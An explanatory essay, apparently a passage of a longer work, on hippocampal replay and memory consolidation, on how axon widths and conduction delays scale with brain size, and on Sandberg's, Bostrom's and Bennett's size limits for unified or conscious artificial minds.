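Changing the cortex all at once would damage knowledge already stored there. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this problem in an artificial neural network, a program that stores knowledge in the strengths of connections between simple units. The network learned a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive–dishtowel", and then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". People who learn both lists can still recall more than half of the first after mastering the second. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got any of the second right, which McCloskey and Cohen called catastrophic interference.

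The cause is that many facts share the same connections. Suppose one connection represents how likely a bird is to fly, and each example moves its strength a tenth of the way towards 1 for a flying bird or 0 for a penguin:

new strength = old strength + 0.1 × (example − old strength)

If the strength starts at 0.9, ten penguins in a row reduce it to 0.31, and the network predicts that robins will stay on the ground. If nine flying birds follow each penguin, the strength never falls below 0.81.

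McClelland and colleagues found something similar in a network that had learned facts about plants and animals. When they repeatedly taught it that penguins can swim but not fly, it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they could also swim but not fly. The network learned about penguins more slowly when the new facts were mixed with the old ones, but with very little interference.

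Storing each fact on separate connections would avoid the damage, but the network could no longer generalise. After learning only that a sparrow is a bird, McClelland's network could also predict what sparrows have and can do, because it represented them much like robins and canaries. A brain that needs both quick learning and generalisation therefore benefits from two stores, with the fast one feeding the slow one a mixture of old and new memories.

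The division between the hippocampus and the cortex is less clear than this suggests. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* notes that people and animals can learn general patterns within minutes, and that the hippocampus seems to contribute. The cortex can also learn quickly when a new memory fits existing knowledge, according to *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways*.

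### Replay in the hippocampus

Wilson and McNaughton (1994) provided the first strong evidence that groups of cells repeat their waking activity in sleep. They recorded from 49 to 74 hippocampal cells at once in each of three rats while the rat slept, looked for food in a box or on a track, and slept again. Many of the cells were place cells, which fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells with overlapping spots fired together as the rat moved, and they fired together more often in the second sleep than in the first. Pairs of active cells with separate spots showed no such increase.

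The effect faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes, but the researchers estimated that figure from only three points per rat and assumed that one of them was the baseline. Their analysis covered pairs of cells, so it could not show whether the cells replayed a whole path in order. Skaggs and McNaughton later found that they did, according to *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep's Function on Memory and Cognition*.

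Replay is strongest during ripples, brief bursts of oscillation at roughly 100 to 200 cycles a second. *Brain neural patterns and the memory function of sleep* attributes them to neurons in the hippocampal area CA3, which spontaneously fire together and excite the next area, CA1. Excitatory and inhibitory cells in CA1 then interact to produce the fast rhythm. In Wilson and McNaughton's rats, ripples lasted 74 ms on average and came about 1.7 seconds apart.

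Replay in ripples is much faster than the original experience. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* reports about 20 times the speed of the animal's movement, while *Electrical Synapses Contribute to Sleep‐Dependent Declarative Memory Retention* reports a factor of 5 to 10. At 20 times the speed, two places that a rat passes 400 ms apart are replayed 20 ms apart. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity works over gaps about this short, so compression could let connections link events that were originally too far apart in time.

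Compression also makes conduction delays matter more. Two signals sent 20 ms apart can arrive together or 40 ms apart if the delays on their paths differ by 20 ms. Delays would distort a slower replay less, and the brain seems to produce that too. Louie and Wilson (2001), in *Temporally structured replay of awake hippocampal ensemble activity*, found that patterns from tens of seconds to minutes of a rat's behaviour recurred in REM sleep at about their original speed.

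### Timing the message for the cortex

A ripple, a burst of activity in the hippocampus, has little effect on the cortex if it arrives during the silent part of a cortical slow wave. The sleeping cortex also produces spindles, rhythms of roughly 10 to 16 cycles a second that last about a second. In the usual account, ripples fall within spindles, and spindles within the active part of slow waves, so the cortex receives the replayed pattern when it can respond. Slow waves last about a second, much longer than conduction delays, so the delays hardly disturb this alignment.

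*Deltas' and spindles' cross-area synchronization and ripple subtypes*, a study of rats, reports that learning coupled the slow waves and spindles of the hippocampus more tightly to those of the cortex, and that ripples became more synchronised with the cortical rhythms. Large ripples were associated with stronger connectivity from the hippocampus to the prefrontal cortex, and small ones with stronger connectivity in the opposite direction, so the cortex probably also sends signals to the hippocampus.

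*Electrophysiological mechanisms of human memory consolidation* reported about three ripples a minute in people. Replay of previously seen pictures increased during ripples in non-REM sleep but not during waking ripples.

### Which experiences come back

The rat figures give a rough limit on how much the brain can replay. At 20 times normal speed, a 74 ms burst covers about 1.5 seconds of experience. With one burst every 1.7 seconds, an hour of deep sleep could cover about 52 minutes of running once, if every burst contained replay. The cortex needs many repetitions, so the brain has to select which experiences to replay.

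Ripples during waking may determine which experiences the brain replays in sleep. For *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples* (2023, final version 2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus of mice running through a maze. The set of active cells changed gradually from run to run, so the researchers could tell from the firing which run the mouse was on as well as where it was in the maze. When the mice paused to consume a reward, ripples occurred on some runs, and their content usually matched the run that had just ended. During later sleep, ripples continued to replay the runs that waking ripples had replayed most often.

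Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023), in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, found a similar link in rats that ran on two tracks. Sleep replay of a track increased with the number of laps and decreased with familiarity, and the number of waking replays predicted which track the rats would replay more in sleep. Both studies report correlations, so waking ripples might mark an experience for replay in sleep, or something else, such as how rewarding the experience was, might increase replay both in waking and in sleep.

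### What happens when researchers interfere

To test whether memory depends on ripples, researchers detect each one as it starts and disrupt it with an electrical pulse. Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues did this in *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009), and rats that lost ripples after training did worse on a spatial memory task. In *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010), rats trained on two tasks every day, and the researchers disrupted ripples during the rest after only one of them. The rats learned that task more slowly than the other.

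A 2026 study, *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, extended the method to rats that could learn new associations quickly because they already knew similar ones. Pulses of 0.3 ms at the start of each ripple interfered with this fast learning, although the experiment had only four rats. Conversely, lengthening ripples improves memory, according to the review *Memory engram stability and flexibility*.

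These experiments are good evidence that the brain needs ripples to consolidate some memories. They are weaker evidence that it needs replay, because a pulse disrupts everything the hippocampus does during a ripple, including activity that doesn't repeat an experience.

Cueing tests the content of replay more directly. Rasch, Büchel and colleagues (2007), in *Odor cues during slow-wave sleep prompt declarative memory consolidation*, had people learn while smelling an odour, then released the same odour during deep sleep. The participants retained more of the memories that depend on the hippocampus, but no more of a skill that does not. The odour had no effect when it was released during REM sleep or waking, or when it had been absent during learning, so it must have worked through its link with the learned material rather than by deepening sleep in general. *Odor-evoked category reactivation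 in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex during sleep* paired a different odour with each of four kinds of object and found that the odours reactivated category information in the sleeping cortex.

Other results don't fit the standard account. If replay changes synapses in the usual way, blocking the receptors responsible should prevent consolidation. *Electrical Synapses Contribute to Sleep‐Dependent Declarative Memory Retention* cites earlier work in which blocking either AMPA or NMDA receptors, the main candidates, did not impair consolidation of memories for facts and events during sleep. Either other mechanisms can consolidate these memories or the drugs did not block enough of the signalling.

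It is also unclear whether replay preserves the order of events in people. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded neurons in 17 epilepsy patients. They looked for concept cells, which respond to one particular person or object whether the patient sees a picture or reads the name. Before going to sleep, each patient learned a story built from 6 to 12 of the pictures that had triggered responses. During ripples in deep sleep, pairs of hippocampal concept cells fired together more than other pairs did, with an average correlation of 0.18 against 0.04. But of the 28 hippocampal pairs of picture-selective cells that had a clear firing order, only 11 fired in the order of the story, compared with the 14 expected by chance.

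With 28 pairs, at least 20 had to match for statistical significance, so the study could have missed a weak preference. The evidence that learning caused the shared firing is also weaker than it looks. Selective cells' joint firing during recall correlated at 0.20 with their joint firing in deep sleep, and at 0.22 with their activity before the patients learned the story. The 0.22 correlation was not significant, but it came from about half as many pairs.

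By contrast, the 2026 review *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* describes human recordings in which ripples replayed waking sequences in compressed form and the strength of the replay predicted memory the next day. Niediek and colleagues suggest that their patients differed from rats because a rat's brain can assign place cells to spots as it explores, using an order in which the cells already tend to fire, while a concept cell's meaning is fixed before the story begins. Cells in other areas may record the story's order.

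### Eventual consistency

Engineers who keep copies of the same data on several computers often accept eventual consistency, meaning that the copies may differ for a time but converge once updates stop. If a customer changes her address on a server in Dublin, a server in Sydney may show the old address until the update arrives. Meanwhile, both servers can keep working without waiting for each other.

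The hippocampus stores information before the cortex and passes it on later, much as one server updates another. But the cortex does not become a copy of the hippocampus. A server that accepted the latest update would replace "birds fly" with "penguins don't", whereas the cortex has to fit the exception into existing knowledge about birds. The two also store knowledge in different forms, and some memories may depend on the hippocampus for life. According to one theory, recalling a memory creates another trace of it in the hippocampus, in which case the updates never completely stop.

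Consolidation also loses content. McClelland and colleagues imagine someone who watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon on television during a grandfather's 70th birthday party. If the landing later comes to mind in many settings and the party does not, the cortex keeps Armstrong's words but loses the party. A database that did this would be faulty, but a person can still answer most of the questions that matter. The database analogy therefore fits the timing of consolidation better than its content. The hippocampus and cortex can disagree for days without harm, and they eventually share enough knowledge to give compatible answers.

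### Unity over a day

Unity over a day needs much less communication than unity over a second. In the rats, ripples took up about 4% of deep sleep. If a burst arrives while the cortex is silent, another follows within seconds. Consolidation takes days or longer, so an extra second of delay would hardly matter. Ignition, by contrast, depends on rapid round trips, and a late signal may arrive after the person has had to act.

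H.M. could perceive, reason and respond as one person, although little of what he experienced reached his long-term memory. His case suggests that a mind can be unified at each moment without reconciling its memories later, but that it will then have trouble retaining what it learns from one day to the next.

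## How larger brains cope with longer delays

Memory consolidation can happen slowly, but exchanges that have to finish within a fraction of a second get harder as a brain grows, because signals have farther to travel. Mammals from shrews to whales have the same basic kind of brain at very different sizes. Their axons show how much of the extra delay a larger brain can avoid, and what drawbacks that brings.

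### What it would cost to keep delays constant

Because a myelinated axon's speed is roughly proportional to its width, a path that becomes *s* times as long needs axons *s* times as wide to keep the same delay. The volume of each axon then grows by

width² × length = *s*² × *s* = *s*³

Suppose a brain doubles in length, width and height, so that a 5 cm path becomes 10 cm. Signals that covered the path in 10 ms at 5 m/s must now travel at 10 m/s to keep the same delay. Each axon must therefore be twice as wide, which gives it four times the cross-section. It is also twice as long, so it takes up eight times the space. The brain's volume has also grown eightfold, so the axons would fit if their number had not changed. But a larger cortex has more neurons. If its surface grows fourfold and each square millimetre still sends out the same number of long axons, there are four times as many axons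 to fit in.

White matter, the tissue these axons run through, makes up 27% of a macaque's brain, according to *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*. The table is based on that figure and the simplifying assumption that white matter consists only of long axons of equal width.

| Change in the axons | Delay on a path that took 10 ms | White matter's share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| All become twice as wide | 10 ms | 108% |
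| All become 1.4 times as wide | 14 ms | 54% |
| 5% become twice as wide | 10 ms for those, 20 ms for the rest | 31% |
| None become wider | 20 ms | 27% |

A larger brain cannot widen all its axons enough to keep delays from growing, because the white matter would need more space than the whole brain has. Widening one axon in twenty takes little extra space, but only those axons keep their delays short.

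White matter takes up a larger share of larger brains, even though their delays are longer. The share is about 11% in mice and 40–41% in chimpanzees and humans. In *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, Zhang and Sejnowski link this to the longer fibres that a larger brain needs. They predict that white matter grows roughly as the 4/3 power of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local connections. A brain with eight times as much grey matter would therefore have about sixteen times as much white matter.

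### A few fast axons among many slow ones

In *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling*, Wang, Shultz and colleagues (2008) compared white matter in species from shrews to whales. They found that as brains get larger, white matter shifts from compact axons towards wider ones with more myelin. However, *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that average axon width rises only weakly with brain size, mostly because of the thickest 5% of axons. This pattern is close to the third option in the table.

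Average axon width may rise faster in rodents. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* estimates that the average cross-section of a rodent's axons grows as the 0.318 power of the number of cortical neurons. A cortex with eight times as many neurons would then have axons about 1.4 times as wide on average. The estimate is indirect because it uses the number of non-neuronal cells in the white matter as a stand-in for total axon length.

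Axons within the cortex seem to stay about 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres wide whatever the size of the brain. A small patch of cortex should therefore work about as fast in a whale as in a mouse, and most of the extra delay occurs in the long connections.

The best data on how that delay grows come from the corpus callosum in primates. Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues (2015), in *Correction to ‘The corpus callosum in primates’*, amended a study published earlier that year, in which they had measured the widths of callosal axons and calculated how long signals would take to cross. Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, a preprint that uses such delays to work out how large a conscious mind could be, analysed the corrected table of 15 animals from 14 species. He fitted the relation

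delay ∝ (brain mass)^*b*

If axons widened enough to cancel the extra distance, *b* would be 0. If they did not widen at all, delay would grow in proportion to length, which grows roughly as the cube root of mass, so *b* would be about 0.33. Bennett found 0.224 (uncertainty interval 0.168 to 0.283) for axons of median width and 0.197 (0.116 to 0.289) for fast axons, those wider than 95% of the rest. Both intervals exclude 0 and 0.33, so wider axons make up for part of the extra distance. An eightfold increase in mass, which roughly doubles a brain's length, would make the median delay about 59% longer instead of twice as long.

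Across the whole sample, brain mass varies 148-fold, while the delay varies 3.36-fold for median axons and 3.12-fold for fast ones. If axons were no wider in larger brains, the delay would vary about 5.3-fold.

These results are less clear about whether the fastest axons are a special case. Before the correction, Phillips and colleagues estimated crossing times of 3 to 9 ms for the fast axons and 11 to 38 ms for the median ones, and described the first range as relatively narrow. It is narrower in milliseconds, but the longest time in each range is roughly three times the shortest, and Bennett's two intervals overlap almost entirely. So among primates, the fast axons have shorter delays than the median ones, but their delays are not clearly steadier as brains grow. Bennett's fit also doesn't account for the species' shared ancestry, which could distort the trend, and 15 animals is a small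 sample.

*Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* compares macaques, chimpanzees and humans, and estimates that the expected delay between the hemispheres doubles from macaque to human. Bennett's fit gives a similar increase of 1.8 times (15^0.224), since a human brain is about fifteen times as heavy as a macaque's.

The study also found that the range of delays grows about threefold, so signals that leave together arrive more spread out. A burst of spikes that took 5 ms to arrive in a macaque, from first spike to last, would take about 15 ms in a human, more than half of a 25 ms gamma cycle. The spread comes from the mixture of fibre widths, which is very broad in people. The thinnest human fibres in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* measured 0.16 micrometres. If the 9-micrometre fibres cover 15 cm in 5 ms,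 as their width suggests, the thinnest would need about 280 ms. Few of the thinnest fibres are likely to run that far, so this is an upper limit on the spread.

Such a spread is bad for any mechanism that needs spikes to coincide, but it could give the receiving area a brief record of the recent past, as a travelling wave could.

### Keeping fast work in one hemisphere

A brain can also avoid the delay by keeping a task within a small region. Ringo and colleagues conjectured in *Time is of the essence* (1994) that the two hemispheres specialise for this reason. Most human callosal fibres are less than a micrometre wide, and an average-sized myelinated fibre between the temporal lobes would take over 25 ms to carry a signal one way. The few thick fibres are faster, but Ringo's group argued that they can't carry enough information for a finely detailed task.

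A single crossing between hemispheres would do little harm, but the delays add up when areas have to pass signals back and forth until they settle on an answer. Ten crossings at 25 ms each take 250 ms, whereas ten trips of 5 ms between neighbouring patches take 50 ms. On this view, the neurons for each fast, detailed task gather in one hemisphere. Tasks that share some of those neurons come to be handled there too, so the hemispheres end up doing different work. If this conjecture is right, elephants and whales, with their very large brains, should have highly specialised hemispheres.

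Anatomy gives the conjecture some support. *Corpus Callosum Size* reports brain scans of 11 species of monkeys and apes, including humans. Larger brains had a larger corpus callosum, but it did not grow in proportion to the surface area of the cortex. Relative to that area, humans have the smallest callosum of any primate. Among humans, larger brains favour connections within a hemisphere over those between hemispheres, according to *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*. But the findings would also fit if larger brains were simply saving space on long fibres, and a relatively smaller callosum doesn't show that the hemispheres do different things.

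In *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* (2023), Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues used published data on which hand, paw or foot animals of 28 species prefer, and registered their predictions beforehand. If delay drives specialisation, species with heavier brains should have fewer individuals without a preference. They found no such relation (p = 0.53), and about 30% of animals had no clear preference, whatever the size of their brains. The researchers had also predicted that species with heavier brains would have more right-preferring and more left-preferring individuals, but these species had more of the first and fewer of the second. Using the number of neurons instead of brain mass gave the same results, and only two of the six predictions held.

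The shift to the right is weak evidence about delay, because a left-handed person's hemispheres may be just as specialised as a right-handed person's. Ocklenburg and colleagues suggest that social life may explain the shift, since animals that have to coordinate could benefit from sharing a preferred side. Humans may also account for much of the trend, because they have the heaviest brains in the sample and about 90% of them are right-handed.

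Limb preference is arguably a weak test of the conjecture, though. The comparison of macaques, chimpanzees and humans found that thicker callosal axons connect the areas for movement, touch and vision, while thinner, slower ones connect the prefrontal and parietal areas. Delay should therefore make the hemispheres specialise least in simple limb control and most in functions that rely on the slower fibres. The limb-preference sample also had no elephants or whales, and it included six marsupials, which have no callosum and link their hemispheres through the anterior commissure. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* reports that data are too scarce for a full comparison of specialisation even among primates. The conjecture is plausible, but the most direct test so far gives it little support.

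### Rhythms that keep their speed

György Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer argued in 2013 that the brain's rhythms stay largely the same across species of very different size. If longer delays slowed the brain's timing as a whole, larger brains should have slower rhythms. For example, the circuit described earlier, whose cycle lasts twice the conduction delay, would slow from 50 to 25 Hz if the delay grew from 10 to 20 ms. According to *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks*, their explanation, which draws on Wang's data, is that wider, better insulated axons make up for the longer distances.

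The primate data show that larger brains only partly compensate for longer delays. In the original figures from Phillips and colleagues, latency ranges from 0.12 to 0.36 of a 25 ms gamma cycle for the fast axons and from 0.44 to 1.5 cycles for the median ones. If timing between distant areas depends on the fast axons, most of the others could lag without disturbing it.

A larger brain may not need to compensate for longer delays to keep the same gamma frequency. If circuits within a patch of cortex set the frequency, it would stay the same even if the hemispheres never fired in step. The preserved rhythms would then be evidence that local processing keeps its pace, but not that distant areas stay coordinated. To test for coordination, researchers would have to compare the phase relations between matching pairs of areas in small and large brains. Specialisation could also reduce the need for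 coordination, since a hemisphere that finishes a fast task by itself does not have to keep time with the other.

### Elephants and whales

The fits allow a rough guess about brains larger than ours. An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kg, nearly four times as much as a human's. If the primate trend continued to that size, which nobody has shown, the median callosal delay would rise from 38 ms in humans to about 51 ms, and the delay on fast axons would rise from 9 ms to about 12 ms. The seven round trips, or fourteen crossings, that ignition took in the earlier toy calculation would last about 700 ms on the elephant's median axons but only about 160 ms on its fast ones. Thick, fast axons are therefore worth their space for the few signals that must go back and forth across the whole brain, including those between hubs. The slower majority of axons can carry signals that only have to cross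 once or that remain useful for hundreds of milliseconds.

Most of a larger brain's long axons are slow, so it gains more by finishing detailed work locally and sending only the result. Its regions then share information more selectively, but they can still share everything that matters. For example, when one hemisphere has recognised a word by itself, the word can reach the other in a single crossing.

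Large animals' bodies work with long delays, but no study shows that elephants or whales are less unified than smaller mammals. From shrews to elephants, legs get about a hundred times longer while the top conduction speed of the nerves that control movement hardly rises, so a large animal may have to predict the results of its movements instead of waiting to feel them. An elephant's smooth walk may come from good prediction, so it doesn't show how quickly the elephant's hemispheres share what they perceive.

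A matching task could measure how long signals take to cross between an elephant's hemispheres. Experimenters could train elephants to respond only when two textures match, then touch both textures to the same side of the body on some trials and one to each side on others. If touch signals in elephants go mainly to the opposite hemisphere, as they do in people, comparing textures across the midline requires the corpus callosum. The extra time on those trials would give an estimate of the crossing time, probably tens of milliseconds. If Ringo's group is right, the extra time should grow as the textures become finer, because the hemispheres would have to exchange more detail than the thick fibres can carry.

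## How large an artificial mind could be and stay unified

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, more than a million times faster than a spike in even a thick axon. A machine could therefore be far larger than an elephant's brain and its signals could still cross it as quickly. But its parts also work much faster than neurons, so its latency ratio can be far worse than a brain's.

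### How the choice of step changes the ratio

The table divides the time a signal needs to cross each system by the duration of one local step. The chip's figures come from *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post by Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of technology. He assumes that signals on a chip travel at a tenth of the speed of light. A fibre halfway round the Earth is about 20,000 km long. The 50 ms step is the time a program takes to write one word at 20 words a second.

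| System | Crossing time | Local step | Latency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 10 cm at 5 m/s | 20 ms | 25 ms gamma cycle | 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 |
| Chip | 0.3 ns | 1 ns clock tick | 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3 |
| Hall 100 m long | 0.5 µs | 1 ns clock tick | 500 ÷ 1 = 500 |
| Hall 100 m long | 0.5 µs | 50 ms per word | 0.0005 ÷ 50 = 0.00001 |
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 100 ms | 1 ns clock tick | 100,000,000 ÷ 1 = 100,000,000 |
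| Opposite sides of the Earth | 100 ms | 50 ms per word | 100 ÷ 50 = 2 |

Signals crossing a planet-sized machine arrive a hundred million steps late by one measure and two steps late by the other. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* supposes, for the sake of argument, that a computer needs 1,000 transistor flips in a row to capture the effect of one neural spike. At one flip per nanosecond, that gives an intermediate step of 1 µs, so the delay is 0.5 steps across the hall and 100,000 steps across the planet.

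The most useful step is probably the longest stretch of work that a part can do before it needs results from other parts. Suppose a language model has 100 layers, and half of each layer's work happens on each side of the Earth. If the halves must exchange results after every layer, one word takes at least 100 × 100 ms, or 10 seconds. In the hall, the same exchanges take 50 µs, a thousandth of the 50 ms step. A delay of 100 ms would hardly slow two complete models that only swap finished paragraphs, but they would share much less information.

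### Keeping a planet in step

*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) uses the same ratio to ask how large a thinking machine could be. Sandberg estimated a ratio of about 1 for the human brain, using a length of 0.1 m, signals at 100 m/s and a cycle of 1 ms. His signals and cycle are both much faster than those in the table, and the two differences nearly cancel. He estimated a ratio of about 3 for the Internet, which fits its size of 1,000 km only if the cycle is again about 1 ms. He also mentions intercontinental delays of hundreds of milliseconds, which would make the ratio a hundred times larger.

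If every part of a machine has to keep in step with every other, a signal must be able to cross the whole machine within one cycle. The later post turns this into a limit:

largest radius = cycle time × speed of light ÷ 2

If a signal travelling at the speed of light must cross the machine within one cycle, a 1 ns cycle limits the radius to 15 cm. A planet-sized machine with a radius of 6,000 km needs a cycle of at least 12,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s = 0.04 s, so it can run at no more than 25 cycles a second, about the pace of the brain's beta rhythm. If each part has to wait for a reply, the maximum rate halves to 12.5 cycles a second. In the 1999 paper, Sandberg estimated that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 km before delays began to slow it down. Light covers that distance in 100 ms, and he assumed that a human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds.

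Sandberg allows for larger machines made of units that each keep in step internally and exchange results with one another more slowly. He sketches one called Zeus, a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km. Its processing nodes would be about 0.3 mm wide and switch in picoseconds. Each node would have a ratio of 1, compared with about 40 billion for the whole sphere. The nodes would form a layer 1,350 m thick around an interior packed with connections, much as grey matter surrounds white matter. Only about 1% of the links would be long, but these would still take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes.

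Making the machine smaller does not help if its parts speed up by a larger factor. Another of Sandberg's designs packs its processors into a 100 km sphere of matter as dense as an atomic nucleus. Its ratio of signal delay to operation time is about 3 × 10²⁰, because nuclear reactions are so fast.

Slower parts allow larger units to stay in step. They also produce less heat, which limits the size of the whole machine. In the blog post's example, running the parts at 3% of full speed cuts the heat per cubic metre a thousandfold and lets the machine's radius grow 1,000 times, from 470 m to 470 km. The radius of each in-step unit can grow only about 32 times, so the machine contains about 32,000 times as many units. Sandberg concludes that it becomes less unified.

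He thinks such a hierarchy could still be one mind because the human brain has a similar arrangement. Fast local systems handle most tasks, slower ones step in when needed, and the person feels like a single agent despite the delays. He offers the extension to larger minds as a conjecture. It is a large extrapolation, because the brain's areas are about one cycle apart, while the machine's parts would go through billions of cycles before a signal reached them from the other side.

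Human societies show what can happen at such ratios. According to the forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, when news took months to travel, the delay was more than a billion times the timescale of thought. Languages and beliefs drifted apart because local groups changed them faster than the changes could spread. Engineers could limit such drift in an artificial mind by making its units hold back lasting changes until the others had received them, and copies of one program might agree on some things without exchanging messages. This could preserve a common purpose, but it would not let information on one side guide a quick response on the other. Similarly, a commenter on the post thinks that a mind might span the Earth and the moons of Jupiter, but that a single consciousness probably could not.

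### Ten milliseconds there and back

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the components of a machine could communicate about two million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of one of the book's chapters. He limited size by requiring that a signal could travel between any two parts and back within 10 ms, which allows 5 ms each way. The fastest nerve fibres conduct at about 120 m/s, so a brain made entirely of them could be 0.6 m across. A sphere that wide has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, about eighty human brains. With signals two million times faster, a machine could be 1,200 km across, about a third of the width of the Moon.

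Long tracts in the human brain typically conduct at 5 m/s, not 120 m/s. At that speed, requiring a 10 ms round trip would limit a brain to 2.5 cm. A human brain meets the requirement only if its widest axons conduct as fast as their width suggests, and most of its long connections don't meet it. The brain is unified anyway, so a 10 ms round trip can't be a general condition for being one mind, though it is a sensible requirement for some tasks.

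### Bennett's speed limit on a conscious moment

Bennett, whose analysis of callosal delays in primates appeared earlier, derives a size limit for conscious experience in the same preprint. The paper has not been through peer review. It treats a conscious moment as a window of time lasting θ seconds, and the moment's "ingredients" as physical facts about the system, such as the firing of particular neurons. Bennett then makes two assumptions:

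- Simultaneity: at some instant within the window, all the ingredients are true together.
- Exchange: within the same window, the places that hold the ingredients influence one another in both directions.

He calls the combination Chord, after notes that sound together. The weaker alternative, Arpeggio, requires only that each ingredient be true at some time during the window.

The limit follows from the travel times. If two places must exchange signals within the window, the trip out and the trip back together take at most θ. At least one of the two trips then takes no more than θ ÷ 2, so at a top speed of *v* the places are at most *v*θ ÷ 2 apart. If the network needs at most *h* such links to join any two places, the greatest distance between them is *h* × *v*θ ÷ 2. Bennett writes this as

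*D* ≤ κ*v*θ, where κ = *h* ÷ 2

Here *D* is the greatest distance between any two of the places. When every place exchanges signals directly with every other, *h* is 1 and κ is ½. When they all exchange signals with one central hub, *h* is 2 and κ is 1. With a window of 20 ms and signals at 10 m/s, the largest moment is 10 cm across with direct exchange and 20 cm across with a hub, so a brain 15 cm across would need the hub.

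Bennett also simulated 10 to 80 places on a circle, with small random delays added to each message. Unity broke down close to the predicted sizes. The success rate fell to half when a single crossing took 86% to 100% of the window with a hub, or 41% to 50% with direct exchange. This confirms the geometry but is little evidence about minds, because the simulation counted a moment as unified only if all its exchanges finished in time.

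A longer window would raise the size limit, but Bennett argues that a window can't last longer than its ingredients do, at least if they overlap because they persist. He puts the lifetime of a cortical state at 10 to 100 ms. With a 50 ms window and a conduction speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 50 cm with a hub and 25 cm with direct exchange, so a human brain fits either way. However, the median delay across the human corpus callosum is 38 ms, so a round trip takes 76 ms, longer than the window. Only the faster fibres, with a round trip of about 18 ms, could complete the exchange in time.

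### Ants, implants and a machine the size of the Earth

Bennett applies the limit to ant colonies, among other systems. Ants carry messages by walking, at around 1 cm a second, so news takes about 1,000 seconds to cross a colony 10 m wide, far too long to fit in a window of milliseconds. But scent trails can last for hours, and if a colony's ingredients were slow states like these, a window of 10,000 seconds would allow a moment 100 m across. The size limit by itself therefore doesn't rule out a conscious colony. Bennett doubts, however, that such colony-wide statistics are true at a single instant in the way that a pattern of neural firing is.

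If the window for integration lasts tens of milliseconds, a group of people in conversation is not a unified system, because each turn takes hundreds of milliseconds or longer. A person whose brain implant exchanges signals with a nearby computer in 10 ms could form a unified system with it, since the round trip fits within a window of 20 to 50 ms. If the computer were far away on a slow network, the two would be separate systems taking turns.

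For machines linked by fibre, *v* is 200,000 km/s, so a 50 ms window allows a distance of 10,000 km × κ and a 1 µs window allows 200 m × κ. A hall 100 m long just fits the 1 µs window with direct exchange, provided that the equipment at each end adds no delay. A machine with parts on opposite sides of the Earth, 20,000 km apart by fibre, needs a window of 100 ms with a hub or 200 ms with direct exchange, so 50 ms is too short.

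Yet under the formula, the machine can fit the 50 ms window if its network has more intermediate stops. For example, five data centres could stand in a row, 5,000 km apart, with each exchanging signals only with its neighbours. The row has four links, so κ is 2 and the limit rises to 20,000 km. Each pair of neighbours completes its round trip in exactly 50 ms, but a signal takes 100 ms to travel from one end to the other, by which time the moment is over. It is hard to see why two places should belong to the same moment if they can't affect each other during it. If every pair must exchange signals within the window, by whatever route, the limit is at most *v*θ ÷ 2, or 5,000 km for a 50 ms window, and extra stops never increase it.

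### Serial hardware and simultaneity

A machine that is small enough may still fail the simultaneity requirement. In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, Bennett (2026) proves that things can each happen within a window without ever happening at the same time. Suppose a processor represents "red" at one tick and "moving left" at the next. Both occur within the two ticks, but the processor doesn't represent something red moving left at either tick.

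If an experience needs *n* contributors active together and the hardware can activate at most *c* at once, with *c* smaller than *n*, the full set is never active at any instant, although the hardware can still activate each one in turn. If Chord is right, software on a strictly serial processor could not have any experience that depends on two or more simultaneous contributors, even if it behaved exactly like a conscious person. Bennett thinks that a language model in a data centre easily meets the size limit but may fail on simultaneity, because it computes in stages and updates only part of itself at each tick.

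He notes that real computers are never perfectly serial, so the claim depends on which scale of simultaneous activity matters. He also treats Chord as a working hypothesis that evidence could overturn.

Computer memory raises a more serious problem. Bennett's mathematics shows that if each ingredient stays true until the window ends, all of them must eventually be true together. Memory keeps ingredients true in this way, since a processor that stores "red" at the first tick still holds it when "moving left" arrives at the second. Bennett could reply that a stored number isn't a contributor because it does nothing until the processor reads it. But he counts the state of synapses among a brain's possible ingredients, and a synapse also has little effect until a spike arrives. It is unclear why passive states should count in brains but not in chips.

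If they do count, the limit on window length also weakens. A number can stay in memory unchanged for hours, and even a one-second window would allow a fibre-linked machine with a hub to be 200,000 km across. The limit on its size then comes from how soon it has to respond.

### Why a moment's parts should be true at one instant

Bennett's exchange requirement rules out cases where two distant neurons are in the right states at the same time only by coincidence. It would be odd if that alone made them part of one experience. This is a good argument for requiring interaction, but it does not explain why the states of the interacting parts must also all hold at one instant.

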